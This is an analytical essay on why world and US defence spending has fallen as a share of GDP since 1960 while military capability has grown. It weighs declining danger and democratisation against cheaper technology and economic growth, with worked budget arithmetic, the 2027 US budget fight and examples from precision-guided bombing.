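# Falling defence spending as a share of GDP and rising military capability: the evidence, the explanations and what they imply for AI arms races

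## What defence spending shares measure and how they have moved

For most of the period since 1960, states have spent a shrinking share of GDP on their armed forces. Meanwhile, those forces acquired guided weapons, satellites and computer networks, and seemed to grow more capable. Scholars and defence analysts offer four main explanations. States may arm less because they face less danger. Technology may have made military capability cheaper. Economies may have grown faster than military budgets, so that a smaller share of GDP still buys more. Or weapons may have become so expensive that states field fewer of them, in which case forces have gained less capability than their equipment suggests.

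The pattern matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people often look to defence budgets for signs of an arms race, in which rival states expand their forces in response to each other. Whether a budget would show an arms race depends on what a spending share measures, which is less than its prominence in political debate suggests.

### Burden, spending and capability

The military burden, or defence share, is military expenditure divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) uses the term this way in its yearly survey of world military spending. Real spending is military expenditure adjusted for inflation. Military capability is what a force can do against a given opponent, not what it costs or how many people and weapons it has.

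The burden is a ratio, so it depends on GDP as well as on spending. A study of US defence affordability by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, gives Japan in 2020 as an example. Japanese defence spending fell by 0.9 per cent after inflation, yet the burden rose from 0.99 to 1.02 per cent of GDP because the economy contracted by more. Between 2016 and 2025, by SIPRI's figures, US spending grew by 11 per cent in real terms while the burden fell from 3.4 to 3.1 per cent. China's real spending grew by 62 per cent over the same period, but its burden was 1.7 per cent in both years.

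Capability and spending can also change independently. A pay rise for soldiers raises spending but may add nothing to what they can do. If an opponent installs better air defences, a bomber fleet becomes less capable even if its owner has spent as planned. During the war in Ukraine, sanctions forced Russia to find new suppliers for components at higher prices, which raised its procurement costs, according to SIPRI. But at the same time, bulk purchases of cheap drones partly made up for the aircraft and armoured vehicles it had lost.

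AEI concludes that the share of GDP spent on defence can help set a maximum for military spending but is a poor way to set a minimum. The share measures the burden of defence on an economy, so it can indicate that a state is spending more than it can bear. But an army's needs do not shrink in a recession or grow in a boom. Politicians still use the share as a minimum, as when they set allies a target percentage of GDP.

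### The growth identity

In any one year, the capability that a state buys is the product of three terms:

capability bought = defence share × real GDP × capability per dollar

Capability per dollar is the military capability that one inflation-adjusted dollar of spending buys. When quantities multiply, their growth rates roughly add, so:

growth in capability bought ≈ growth in defence share + growth in GDP + growth in capability per dollar

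The first two terms on the right together give the growth of real spending.

Suppose the defence share falls from 9 to 3 per cent of GDP over 60 years, a decline of about 1.8 per cent a year. If real GDP grows by 3 per cent a year, real defence spending still grows by about 1.1 per cent a year with compounding. After 60 years, GDP is almost six times as large and the defence share is a third of what it was, so the state spends about twice as much on defence as it did at the start.

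If capability per dollar stays constant, the doubled budget buys twice as much capability each year. If capability per dollar improves by 1 per cent a year, the budget ends up buying about three and a half times as much, and if it worsens by 1 per cent a year, hardly any more. Both rates are well within the range over which analysts disagree, so a falling share alone is a poor guide to how much capability a country is buying.

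The identity also shows how the four explanations differ. A decline in danger would lower the defence share, since governments that feel safer choose to spend less of their income on arms. The economic growth explanation depends on the GDP term. The claims that technology has made capability cheaper and that weapons keep getting more expensive are rival accounts of capability per dollar, though both can be true of different equipment.

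This is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever caused the changes. Analysts cannot observe capability per dollar directly. To infer it from the other terms, they first need a measure of capability, and any errors in that measure carry over into the estimate. The result also depends on the price index. Suppose a new fighter costs 50 per cent more than its predecessor after general inflation. An analyst who adjusts budgets for general inflation will record lower capability per dollar unless the new aircraft is at least 50 per cent better. An analyst who uses a defence price index may record lower real spending instead. The identity holds only if the same index is used for both GDP and the defence budget.

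The terms are also linked, because economic growth pushes up wages and armies have to compete for recruits. AEI calculates that the total cost of the US military per service member, including equipment, operations and bases as well as pay, has grown by 2.7 per cent a year above inflation since 1950. The US economy grew by 3.1 per cent a year over nearly the same period. The share of GDP needed to maintain a force of constant size would therefore have shrunk by about 0.4 per cent a year. That margin is small, and if the two rates had been reversed, the United States would have had to spend a rising share of GDP or keep reducing the size of its force.

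### Yearly budgets and long-lived forces

Defence spending is a flow, measured per year, while a military force is a stock that a state builds over decades and that wears out slowly. An air force that buys ten aircraft a year, each with a service life of 30 years, will eventually have a steady fleet of 300. If the government then halves the orders, the fleet loses ten old aircraft a year and gains five new ones. After five years it still has 275 aircraft, on half the procurement budget, and it takes 30 years to fall to its new level of 150. Someone comparing the budget and fleet in the fifth year might wrongly conclude that the air force had learned to do nearly the same job for half the money.

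US defence spending fell from 6.0 per cent of GDP in 1986, late in the Cold War, to 2.9 per cent in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* (2026). In 1999 the US military still relied heavily on ships, aircraft and tanks from the build-up of the 1980s, so part of the apparent efficiency of the 1990s came from earlier spending.

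New money is just as slow to turn into forces. Congress passed a large one-time addition to the defence budget in 2025, and almost a year later the Pentagon had committed only half of it to contracts and other uses, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. SIPRI reports a similar delay in aid to Ukraine: by the end of 2025, the Pentagon had paid out $65.1 billion of the $127 billion that Congress allotted it for that purpose between 2022 and 2025. The growth identity therefore describes what a state adds in a year, not its total stock of military equipment.

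### The world since 1960

Estimates commonly put world military spending at about 6 per cent of GDP in 1960. That figure is less certain than later ones. The world total that SIPRI charts starts only in 1988 and omits 1991, for which SIPRI has no data on the Soviet Union. The decline is not in doubt, though. Our World in Data's *Long-run trends in military spending and personnel*, published in 2018, found that shares had fallen broadly across world regions since the end of the Second World War, while total real spending had risen substantially in recent decades.

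World defence spending fell from 6 per cent of GDP in 1960 to 2.2 per cent in 2016. The share declined by about 1.8 per cent a year, the same pace as in the worked example. It then rose to 2.4 per cent in 2024 and 2.5 per cent in 2025. Spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, the highest level SIPRI has recorded, after eleven consecutive years of real growth.

In the half-century before 2016, the share was falling, so real spending rose only when GDP grew faster than the share fell. Since then, both have risen. Real spending grew by 41 per cent between 2016 and 2025, or about 3.9 per cent a year. GDP growth contributed about 2.5 percentage points of that and the rising share about 1.4, though this split could be off by half a point because SIPRI rounds shares to one decimal place.

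The increase in 2025 came from outside the United States. US spending fell by 7.5 per cent, mainly because Congress approved no new money for military aid to Ukraine, while spending in the rest of the world rose by 9.2 per cent. The US share, which is the one most often in the news, is moving in the opposite direction to the world trend.

### The United States since the 1960s

Defence fell from 49 per cent of the US federal budget in 1962 to 13 per cent now, according to a Brookings Institution analysis reported in *America's defense budget is being squeezed to its lowest share* (Pringle, 2026). Total federal spending was 18.2 per cent of GDP in 1962, which implies that defence spending was about 9 per cent of GDP. After the Korean War, defence spending averaged 6.6 per cent of GDP from 1954 to 1990 and 3.2 per cent from 1991 to 2023, according to AEI.

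The US share has fallen unevenly. In the Congressional Research Service series, it was down to 4.6 per cent of GDP by 1979, after the withdrawal from Vietnam. It rose to 6.0 per cent in 1986, fell to 2.9 per cent by 1999, and climbed again to 4.6 per cent in 2010 with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It has drifted down since, to an estimated 2.8 per cent in 2026, which Brookings describes as the lowest level since the Second World War.

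US defence spending fell from about 9 per cent of GDP in 1962 to 2.8 per cent in 2026, and the share shrank by 1.8 per cent a year on average. Nearly all of the net fall had happened by 1999, and the 2026 share is only a tenth of a percentage point below the 1999 share. An explanation based on technology of the past 25 years has to account for this small net change and for the large rises and falls in between.

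Real US defence spending, unlike its share of GDP, is near its highest level since the Second World War, according to AEI. The Senate Appropriations Committee described its 2027 bill as the largest annual investment of its kind in US history in real terms, but substantially below the Cold War average as a share of GDP. Both descriptions are correct, though they give opposite impressions of whether the United States is arming.

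Projections differ because they rest on different assumptions about Congress. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that current law continues, and projects that the share will fall to 2.7 per cent in 2027 and 2.4 per cent in 2036, compared with an average of 4.1 per cent over the past 50 years. In that projection, defence spending grows by about 2.2 per cent a year in dollars, roughly in step with inflation, while the economy grows by 1.8 per cent a year in real terms, so the falling share would reflect roughly flat spending after inflation. The Trump administration's plans, as tabulated by the Congressional Research Service, would instead raise the share to 3.1 per cent in 2027 and 3.4 per cent in 2030. Brookings expects about 3 per cent through 2030.

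### Why published US figures disagree

Reputable sources give figures for US defence spending as a share of GDP that differ by nearly half a percentage point within three years, mostly because they count different things.

| Share of GDP | Year | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 2025 | Military expenditure including aid to other states, $954 billion | SIPRI |
| 2.9% | Fiscal 2025 | Discretionary defence outlays, $893 billion | CBO |
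| 2.8% | Fiscal 2026 | Discretionary defence outlays, projected at $885 billion | CBO |
| 3.22% | Fiscal 2027 | Budget authority in the Senate committee's bill, $1,072.7 billion | Senate Appropriations Committee |

The US fiscal year runs from October to September. Congress votes on discretionary spending each year in its spending bills, while mandatory spending is set by other laws. Outlays are the cash the Treasury pays out. Budget authority is permission to commit money, which may not be paid out until years later.

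SIPRI's figure for 2025 is higher than CBO's partly because SIPRI counts military aid as the donor's spending. It therefore includes US military aid to Israel, which was $3.8 billion in 2025 and comes mostly through the State Department's budget. CBO's figure also leaves out mandatory defence funding. This omission used to matter little, since mandatory funding was only $34 billion in 2024, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 act gave defence an extra 0.6 per cent of GDP in mandatory funding.

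The Senate committee's 3.22 per cent is for a later year and measures budget authority rather than cash spent. Dividing the bill's $1,072.7 billion by the 2027 GDP implied by CBO's tables, about $33.3 trillion, gives 3.22 per cent. CBO projects 2.7 per cent for the same year because it counts the cash that would be spent under existing law. The two measures also differ for fiscal 2026, when defence funding passed $1 trillion (Rogelberg 2026, *Pete Hegseth’s $1.5 trillion Pentagon budget request is DOA*) but the government spent $917 billion by the CBO count that Pringle cites.

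Each of these figures is correct by its own definition, but comparisons across years need to use the same definition throughout. Comparing CBO's 2.8 per cent for 2026 with the Senate's 3.22 per cent for 2027 would suggest that defence spending's share of GDP rose by 15 per cent in one year, when much of that increase comes from the change of definition.

### The $1.5 trillion request for 2027

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for about $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, an increase of more than 40 per cent. That budget authority would equal 4.5 per cent of projected GDP, close to the 4.6 per cent that discretionary defence outlays reached in 2010, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The request does not include the cost of the war with Iran.

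It came in two parts. A base budget of about $1.15 trillion was to go through the ordinary annual spending bills, which need Democratic votes in the Senate. Another $350 billion was to go through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority. Much of the spending on new technology was in the second part. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $53.6 billion for drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The split also distorts the projections above, because the 3.1 per cent that the Congressional Research Service shows for 2027 covers only discretionary outlays and so would not include the reconciliation money.

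The plan was in trouble before the elections because Republicans could not agree on a reconciliation bill. By late October, defence officials and congressional staff were working on a budget closer to $1.1 trillion, according to Rainey (2026), in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request*. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, then wrote to colleagues supporting an approach that requires no more than $1 trillion. The Senate Appropriations Committee, still under Republican control, released a bill of nearly $1.1 trillion. It moved almost $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular funding, with the committee arguing that weapons programmes need steady money.

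As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not agreed on a figure. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that none of the year's twelve spending bills had become law by the end of November and that the government was running on a stopgap that expires on 11 December. Todd Harrison, a defence budget specialist at AEI, saw "zero" chance that Congress would approve even the $1.15 trillion base, according to New York Times reporting cited in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). President Trump still insisted on the full $1.5 trillion. His budget director, Russell Vought, conceded on 5 December that reconciliation was no longer the path and spoke of "different vehicles", but did not give up that total, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

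The most likely next step is another stopgap funding bill. Representative Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat, expects one that lasts into March and allows some defence programmes to exceed their 2026 levels, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. A final budget near $1 trillion would put budget authority at about 3.0 per cent of GDP, and one near $1.1 trillion would put it at about 3.3 per cent.

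## The view that states arm less because they face less danger

If governments arm against danger, a long decline in danger could explain why defence spending has long been falling as a share of GDP. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, has argued for a version of this view, first in a short post with graphs and later in a formal model of how states decide to arm.

### Fearon's graphs and his two causes

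*Militaries* (Fearon, 2013) plots the defence share and the number of soldiers per 1,000 people as measures of military effort, by world region from 1945 to 2007. The spending lines start in 1960, when the World Bank's GDP figures begin. Each point is an unweighted average across countries, so Belgium counts as much as the United States. The graphs therefore describe the typical country, whereas SIPRI's world share mostly reflects a few large spenders.

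Both measures fell steeply in the West, in Asia, and in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Fearon thought it almost looked as if demobilisation after the Second World War had continued for more than 60 years. In Latin America and in the Middle East and North Africa, the clear decline came after the Cold War. In sub-Saharan Africa, the measures may have fallen somewhat from about 2000.

Fearon attributes most of the decline in danger to nuclear weapons. Before 1946, intense conflict among the strongest states dominated international politics, and each needed an army large enough to stop an invasion by the others. Nuclear weapons made such an invasion close to suicidal, whatever the balance of tanks and soldiers. Conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union remained intense into the mid-1960s, but Fearon argues that the major powers have since worried less and less about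 being invaded by each other. He accepts that scholars dispute how much of this change is due to nuclear weapons, and that other factors may have contributed.

His other cause is the spread of democracy. Military spending and army size fall on average when a country becomes democratic, and they tend to fall even when a harsh autocracy becomes milder. Fearon guesses that the reasons are mostly domestic. Autocrats may want large armies to suppress opposition or reward supporters, while elected governments may want small ones that are less likely to stage a coup. But some of the effect could come from reduced danger abroad, since a country has less to fear when its neighbours disarm.

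### What the evidence on democracy controls for

Fearon's claim about democracy rests on statistical models with country and year fixed effects. A country fixed effect gives each country its own baseline, so the model compares democratic Spain with Spain under Franco rather than with Saudi Arabia. This removes the influence of a country's permanent features, such as its geography. A year fixed effect removes the influence of changes that affected all countries in the same year. Suppose a country's defence spending drops from 4 to 3 per cent of GDP after it democratises, while spending elsewhere drops by 0.6 of a percentage point over the same years. The remaining drop of 0.4 of a percentage point is the model's estimate of democracy's effect.

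The year effects control for worldwide trends, which matters because democracy was spreading while defence shares were falling, and the two trends could have coincided without one causing the other. But fixed effects cannot separate a transition to democracy from other changes in the same country at the same time. Poland and Hungary became democracies between 1989 and 1991, as the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance they belonged to, fell apart. The estimated effect of democracy may therefore include spending cuts that came from the end of the Cold War confrontation.

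Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, use the same kind of model to ask whether military spending prevents conflict. They warn that causation may also run the other way, with governments spending more because they expect a war. Studies of democracy face a similar problem, because a government that expects peace may find it easier to both shrink the army and loosen its hold on power.

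Year effects also absorb any effect that nuclear weapons had on all countries equally. The models that support Fearon's democratic explanation therefore cannot test his nuclear one, for which he relies on history and theory.

### The objection from regional averages

In *A phantom decline in militaries*, Childs (2013) added a line for each region's average level of democracy to Fearon's graphs and saw only a weak link between democracy and military effort. Latin America democratised in the 1980s and sub-Saharan Africa moved away from autocracy in the 1990s, yet military effort changed little in either region. Childs thought it more likely that military capability had become cheaper.

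Regional averages are an imprecise test, as Childs acknowledged, because they mix countries that democratised with countries that did not. Blum (2020), in *Democracy's Third Wave and National Defense Spending*, instead examined changes within 110 countries, using data from 1972 to 2013. The third wave is the spread of democracy that began in southern Europe in the mid-1970s. Blum found that democratisation lowered defence spending as a share of GDP by about 10 per cent, with no difference in the effect between world regions.

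An effect of that size would barely show on a regional graph. For a country that spends 2 per cent of GDP on defence, it is 0.2 of a percentage point. If half the countries in a region democratise, the regional average moves by 0.1 of a point. Childs also plotted average scores on a democracy scale, which may be the wrong measure. Blum's *Defense Burden and the Effect of Democracy*, which covers 98 countries from 1992 to 2008, found no significant effect of a country's score on such a scale, but a clear fall in the defence share after a transition to a higher level of democracy.

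Blum's study of the third wave used the spread of democracy between neighbours to address reverse causation. A transition in a neighbouring country makes one at home more likely, for reasons that have little to do with the home country's defence budget. The strategy is reasonable but imperfect because, as Blum notes, democracies may be less threatening and democratisation may ease arms races. A neighbour's transition could therefore lower defence spending at home even without a change in domestic politics.

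The larger difficulty is that a 10 per cent effect is too small to explain most of the fall. If every country had democratised between 1960 and 2016, an effect of that size would have lowered the world defence share from 6 per cent of GDP to 5.4 per cent. The share actually fell by 63 per cent, to 2.2 per cent of GDP. The United States was a democracy throughout, and its share still fell by more than half.

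Winecoff (2013), in *Global Trends in Militarization Needs Global Explanations*, raised a related objection: Western democracies were heavily armed in the middle of the century. He argued that a decline seen almost everywhere needs a cause that operates almost everywhere. His candidates included nuclear weapons, rising wealth and American military dominance, which protects other democracies and sometimes democratising countries. This objection can be consistent with Blum's result, because democratisation helps explain why some countries cut more than the average, while most of the fall in the average needs another explanation.

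### A model of arming under threat

Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) explains how danger could determine military spending. In his model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack each other in each of many periods. Arms help a state deter an attack or take territory, but they also influence how the two states settle other disputes without fighting.

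That last use of arms is wasteful. If both states buy more weapons to gain weight in their disputes, neither gains an advantage and both are poorer. They would do better to limit the competition, and because they deal with each other repeatedly, each has a reason to show restraint as long as the other does. But they can cut only so far, because a state with very few arms becomes a tempting target. Each must keep enough arms for its rival to prefer peace to an attack, a limit Fearon calls the war constraint.

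The constraint is tighter than it first appears, because paying for arms makes peace worth less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace is worth 100 a year to each state, minus 1 for each unit of arms it holds. Attacking is worth 110 a year if the rival has no arms, and 3 less for each unit the rival holds. If arms cost nothing, 3.3 units each would be enough to deter an attack. But paying for those arms lowers the value of peace, so both states need more arms, which lowers the value of peace again. Each state ends up needing 5 units, half as many again as if arms were free, and peace and attack are then both worth 95.

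Fearon's model differs from the usual account of the security dilemma, in which peaceful states arm because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions. In his model, states have to pay for deterrence even when they know each other's intentions.

When technology favours defence, an attack is less likely to pay off against a given level of arms. The war constraint loosens, and each state can spend less without tempting the other to attack. In the example, suppose each unit of arms takes 6 off the value of an attack instead of 3. Two units each are then enough, because attack is worth no more than peace (both are worth 98). Arms deter attack twice as well, but the amount needed falls by more than half because spending less on arms also makes peace worth more. When attack becomes easier or more profitable, states need more arms, and rearmament since 2022 could be read that way.

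Both of Fearon's causes fit this model. Nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike are an extreme case of technology that favours defence, since even a small arsenal can make conquest ruinous. Democracy affects how much an attacker could gain. *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (Fearon 2008) argued that the value of conquest depends on who would set taxes in the conquered territory. A dictator can tax the new subjects for personal benefit. If the citizens of a democracy insist on giving conquered people the same rights as themselves, they have little economic reason to conquer another democracy. In the example, lowering the value of attacking a disarmed rival from 110 to 106 cuts the arms each state needs from 5 units to 3.

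A looser war constraint allows states to spend less but does not force them to. Two states that are safe from invasion may still build up arms to get their way in other disputes. The model also makes it harder to use spending as evidence about technology. A new weapon that makes attack harder could lower defence budgets by making states safer, even if each dollar bought no more military capability.

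### How strongly spending responds to threat

Danger is hard to measure, because wars that deterrence prevented do not appear in the record. In *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) therefore first estimated how likely each country was, in each year, to become involved in a fatal militarised dispute, meaning a clash between states in which people are killed. They based the estimate on factors such as distance, trade, alliances, relative economic size and whether the two states were democracies. They then used this predicted probability to explain military spending, allowing for the size of the economy, the level of democracy and the spending of friends and enemies.

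Across 165 countries between 1950 and 2000, each additional percentage point in a country's predicted probability of a fatal dispute raised its military spending by about 3 per cent. A country whose yearly risk fell from 10 per cent to 5 would therefore spend about 14 per cent less, which is a substantial response. Because the probability is predicted from a country's circumstances, the estimate is less exposed to reverse causation than one based on a count of wars.

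It is still too weak to explain the whole decline. At that rate, a fall of 63 per cent in the world defence share would require the yearly risk of a fatal dispute to fall by about 34 percentage points. In Benmelech and Monteiro's data, which cover 75 years, countries were in armed conflict with another state in only about 3 per cent of the years observed. The data leave out clashes with fewer than 25 deaths, but few countries can ever have faced a risk as high as 34 per cent.

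Two things could make the effect of danger larger than this suggests. First, the predicted probability treats a border skirmish and a world war alike, although mainly the danger of a world war receded. Second, rivals respond to each other. *Forecasting military expenditure* (Böhmelt and Bove, 2014) re-estimated a version of the Nordhaus model and found that when a country's enemies spent 1 per cent more, the country spent about half a per cent more. If two rivals reacted at that rate, an initial cut of 10 per cent by each would grow to about 20 per cent. The necessary fall in risk would then be about 17 percentage points, still more than most countries could have experienced. The reaction may also be weaker than this estimate, because enemies often arm at the same time in response to the same crisis.

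Böhmelt and Bove mainly wanted to find out which variables help to forecast military spending, and measures of danger helped little. They removed one variable at a time and checked the forecasts against data they had held back. Removing the previous year's spending more than tripled the forecast errors. Removing GDP raised them by 1.5 per cent, removing democracy by 0.3 per cent and removing enemies' spending by 0.2 per cent. Removing the number of years since a country's last fatal dispute made almost no difference.

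This is weaker evidence against the danger explanation than it seems, because last year's budget already reflects earlier dangers. A country that has feared its neighbour for 30 years has a large budget for that reason, but the fear helps little in predicting how the budget will change next year. Budgets also adjust slowly. Böhmelt and Bove's estimates imply that a change in danger takes about nine years to have half its full effect, although permanent differences between countries can look like slow adjustment in this kind of model.

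Spending may in turn reduce danger. Benmelech and Monteiro found that a 12 per cent increase in military spending was associated with a 2 per cent lower likelihood of conflict ten years later, relative to the average. For democracies the reduction was 3.6 per cent, while for autocracies the likelihood rose by 0.84 per cent. Earlier arming may therefore have contributed to the later safety, but the effect is small and mostly concerns civil wars.

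How far a government responds to danger also depends on its politics. Elbadawi and Keefer (2014), in *Democracy, Democratic Consolidation and Military Spending*, predicted that a rise in security risks would increase military spending by less where citizens can hold their government to account. Taiwan's defence budget shrank for about two decades while the threat from China grew and China's defence budget rose at double-digit rates. *Threats, Alliances, and Electorates* attributes the decline to Taiwan's transition to democracy, which strengthened popular demand for other kinds of public spending and gave more politicians the power to block increases in the defence budget.

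## The view that technology has made military capability cheaper

Danger and democracy explain less than half of the fall in defence shares. A second view is that states have disarmed less than their budgets suggest, because technology enables each dollar and each soldier to do more. This would let a government maintain or even increase its military capability on a smaller share of GDP. In the growth identity, this would be a rise in capability per dollar.

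### Childs's argument from arms imports

Childs argued in reply to Fearon that spending and troop numbers are poor measures of how well armed a state is. In Childs's view, politics makes defence spending wasteful, in democracies as well as autocracies, and modern weapons need fewer but better-trained soldiers. China had cut many army divisions in the previous decade, yet few people would have called it weaker. Childs compared relying on these measures to seeing computer prices fall and concluding that society was giving up computers.

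Childs therefore added arms imports per 1,000 military personnel, averaged across the countries of each region, to Fearon's graphs as a measure of hardware. Since 1960 this measure had stayed fairly flat everywhere except in the Middle East and North Africa. Childs concluded that states had cut money and soldiers but not arms, and suggested a parallel with Moore's law, in Childs's version the observation that the processing power of computer chips doubles every 18 months. Each new generation of chips makes the previous one cheaper. If the same is true of weapons, states can sustain or increase their capability with less money and fewer people.

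The import figures come from SIPRI, which values each delivery using a unit it devised. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* explains that the unit is based on the known production costs of a core set of weapons. SIPRI values other weapons by comparing their size, performance, electronics and year of production with the core set. A used weapon counts for 40 per cent of a new one, or 66 per cent if the supplier has refurbished it. The figures include guided bombs but exclude unguided bombs, ammunition, small arms and trucks.

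The unit is a rough guide to capability. A French Rafale fighter and an American-designed F-35A each count as 55 million units, although only the F-35A is a stealth aircraft. The unit is also badly suited to showing that capability has become cheaper, because it starts from production costs. A flat line would not show that capability had risen, since it could mean either that states bought the same amount of capability each year or that they devoted the same resources to buying it.

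The measure also omits weapons that states design and build for themselves. In 2021, for example, Russia delivered 200 engines to China for bombers and transport aircraft of Chinese design, and SIPRI counted the engines as imports, but not the aircraft. Childs acknowledged the omission, but thought imports a reasonable guide for most of the world, since the largest producers are in the West and the former Soviet Union. However, those producers also do much of the world's military spending, and the United States alone accounted for a third of it in 2025.

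Dividing by the number of soldiers creates another problem, because arms imports per soldier could stay flat while the defence share of GDP fell, even if the price of capability didn't change. Vision of Humanity (2024) reports that the number of service members per 100,000 people worldwide fell from close to 700 in the early 1970s to 350 in 2020. World population roughly doubled over the same period, so the total number of soldiers hardly changed. If arms imports per soldier were also flat, total imports would have stayed about the same while the world economy grew several times over. Arms imports would then have shrunk relative to GDP, and the defence share could have fallen with them.

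Childs's point about soldiers makes the flat line harder to explain. If machines had been replacing soldiers, arms per soldier should have risen.

Childs also thought the flat line counted against Fearon's nuclear explanation, which would predict a clear drop in imports of conventional arms. But Fearon's argument mainly concerned the major powers, and several of them build most of their own weapons, so a drop in their purchases would barely appear in import data.

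### What happened to Singapore's budget

Childs's most concrete example is Singapore, whose defence spending fell from 5.1 per cent of GDP in 2002 to 4.2 per cent in 2007. Over those years its forces gained 96 tanks, 20 fighters, 20 attack helicopters, six frigates and scores of guided weapons. These figures don't show that Singapore got more capability for less money, because spending can rise while its share of GDP falls.

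According to the *Economic Survey of Singapore 2006*, by the country's Ministry of Trade and Industry, GDP was S$160.9 billion in 2003, 2.0 per cent more than the year before. GDP in 2002 was therefore about S$157.7 billion. The ministry's *Economic Survey of Singapore 2007* (2008) gives S$243.2 billion for 2007. Applying Childs's shares to these figures:

- 2002: 5.1 per cent of S$157.7 billion = S$8.0 billion
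- 2007: 4.2 per cent of S$243.2 billion = S$10.2 billion

Spending rose by 27 per cent before inflation. SIPRI's direct figures, which Perlo-Freeman, Ismail and colleagues published in *Military expenditure data, 2002–11*, are close: S$8.2 billion in 2002 and S$10.0 billion in 2007. After inflation, the increase was 14 per cent. (Their shares, 5.0 and 3.7 per cent, imply a higher GDP for 2007 than the ministry first published.)

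The growth identity gives nearly the same answer. The share fell by 18 per cent, but real GDP grew by about 40 per cent, so real spending should have risen by about 16 per cent. Singapore bought its frigates and jets with a growing budget, so the case illustrates economic growth better than cheaper technology. Weapons may also have become cheaper, but testing that would require knowing what the same capability had cost Singapore earlier. Childs cited both causes, referring to states that "develop economically" as well as to better technology.

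### A general fall and a general cause

Peter Robertson, an economist at the University of Western Australia, and Jingdong Yuan, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, argued for a similar view in *U.S. Military Defense Spending*, written for The National Interest during Donald Trump's first term. They used SIPRI data on 172 countries, which showed that the long fall in US defence spending as a share of GDP was part of a trend across most regions. They argued that budget austerity cannot explain a trend that lasted about sixty years in countries with different governments and enemies. Like Winecoff, they looked for a cause that could apply across these countries.

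They considered whether threats had steadily declined worldwide, or whether all governments had become lax about security, and found both unlikely. They suggested instead that fifty years of military modernisation may have lowered costs, allowing governments to provide security with a smaller share of their budgets. If so, the shares of the 1960s or the 1980s are a poor standard for today, because they reflect what defence used to cost.

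The obvious objection is that weapons keep getting more expensive. The Lowy Institute's *What makes defence spending rise?* (2013) had already quoted Childs's Singapore example and replied that other evidence pointed to rising prices. Robertson and Yuan answer that the objection confuses the cost of a weapon with the cost of defence. If a new aircraft costs three times as much as the old one but can do the work of six, the same work costs half as much.

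The distinction is sound, but the argument from generality is weaker. Robertson and Yuan argue by elimination but leave out economic growth, which is at least as widespread as military technology and lowers the defence share whenever military budgets grow more slowly than GDP. They also dismiss the decline in danger quickly, given Fearon's case for the role of nuclear weapons.

*Free exchange*, an economics column in The Economist, offers a later version of the view. It draws on the idea of cost disease, which comes from the work of the economist William Baumol. Wages rise across an economy as productivity grows, but a string quartet still needs four musicians and as much time as ever to play the same piece. Live music and services such as teaching therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The column argues that defence does not have this problem, which would help to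 explain why world spending would remain below its 1990 share of GDP even if governments kept their promises to rearm.

Armies can avoid cost disease if equipment takes over work that people used to do. But the cost of each US service member has long risen faster than inflation, and capability per dollar improves only if capability per member rises faster than that cost.

### Guided weapons and the cost of hitting a target

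The clearest evidence that technology has made a military task cheaper comes from bombing. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the bombs fall. In *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare*, Hallion lists what it would have taken in three wars to have a 90 per cent chance of hitting a target 60 feet by 100 feet with unguided 2,000-pound bombs from medium altitude. The last column is calculated from the number of bombs.

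| War | Bombs | Aircraft | Circular error | Chance that one bomb hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 9,070 | 3,024 | 3,300 feet | 1 in 3,900 |
| Korea | 1,100 | 550 | 1,000 feet | 1 in 480 |
| Vietnam | 176 | 44 | 400 feet | 1 in 77 |

Small gains in accuracy greatly reduce the number of bombs needed because misses scatter over an area. Halving the typical miss distance concentrates the bombs on a quarter of the area, so four times as many land on any small target near the centre. Between the Korean and Vietnam wars, the typical miss distance (the circular error) fell by a factor of 2.5 and the number of bombs needed fell by a factor of 6.25, which is 2.5 squared. The change from the Second World War to Korea fits this rule less exactly.

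These are calculations, but wartime results were no better. When 47 American bombers attacked the Yawata steelworks in Japan in 1944, one of their 376 bombs hit the target area, and it landed 3,700 feet from the aim point.

Guidance improved bombing accuracy more than better aiming had. A laser-guided bomb steers towards the reflection of a laser beam that an aircraft or a soldier points at the target, so it can correct errors as it falls. Even the first models landed within 20 feet of the aim point on average. For seven years, North Vietnam's Thanh Hoa bridge had survived attacks in which the United States lost dozens of aircraft. On 13 May 1972, four flights of F-4 Phantoms brought it down with laser-guided bombs.

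By the Gulf War of 1991, one aircraft with two laser-guided bombs could do to a power plant what had taken 108 bombers, 1,080 airmen and 648 bombs in the Second World War.

A more expensive weapon can make a military effect, such as hitting a target, cheaper to achieve. *Precision-Guided Munitions*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that guided bombs cost far more than unguided ones. Suppose, with invented prices, that an unguided bomb costs $2,000, a guided bomb $20,000 and a sortie (one flight by one aircraft) $10,000. Hitting Hallion's small target in Vietnam with 176 unguided bombs and 44 sorties would cost $792,000. Using two guided bombs and one sortie would cost $50,000, about a sixteenth as much, even though each guided bomb costs ten times as much as an unguided one.

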